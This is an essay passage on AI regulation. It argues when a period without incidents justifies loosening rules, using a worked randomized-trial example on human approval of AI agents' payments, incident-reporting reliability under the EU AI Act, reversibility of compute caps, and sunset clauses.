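A quiet period is a reasonable ground for trying a looser rule when the harm is common enough to measure, because the trial then provides the missing evidence about the rule's effect. Suppose a rule requires a person to approve any payment above $1,000 that an AI agent makes, and each year 2% of companies still lose money to an agent's mistake. Regulators could raise the limit to $5,000 for 1,000 companies chosen at random. If the change did no harm, about 20 of them would have a loss that year. If it doubled the risk, about 40 would. Regulators could decide in advance to restore the old limit if at least 33 companies had a loss. They would then restore it needlessly in fewer than 1 in 100 trials, and would catch a doubling of the risk almost nine times in ten.

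A trial with a thousand companies gets enough exposure in one year, but a rule against catastrophe would need a record many decades long. The systems must also stay much the same, so the trial should start again if the companies switch to a new kind of agent partway through.

For frontier models, the sceptic's comparison with open-weight models is a better guide. If models of a certain strength have been free to download for several years without serious misuse, lawmakers could raise the threshold at which a strict rule applies to closed models, while still applying the rule to newer, stronger ones. The free downloads matter more here than the lack of misuse, because a criminal could use the open model whatever the rule said.

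Reporting also has to be reliable. If three serious incidents happen each year and each has a 30% chance of being reported, the authorities will hear of none in about a third of years. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Act's definition of a serious incident barely fits the attack on Hugging Face, so an empty European register would be weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong. Loosening the rules when the register is empty would make underreporting worse, because each report would hurt the developer's chances of getting looser rules. Regulators could avoid that by relying on outside searches of a random sample of developers' logs, and by penalizing concealed incidents much more severely than reported ones.

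The step should also be easy to reverse. Small steps limit how much can go wrong at once, but even a small step may be permanent. Regulators can restore a payment limit overnight. If governments raise a cap on computing power by a tenth, however, developers will train larger models that still exist after the cap is lowered, and if one of them publishes its model, nobody can take it back.

Voters' habits make it harder to restore a loosened rule. If people notice safeguards mainly after disasters, a legislature that loosens a rule in a quiet year may never check the results. It could instead loosen the rule for two years, with the old version returning automatically unless legislators vote to keep the change. Some rules that nobody needs would also return this way, which would do little harm if the rule is a reporting duty but a great deal if it is a cap on new models.
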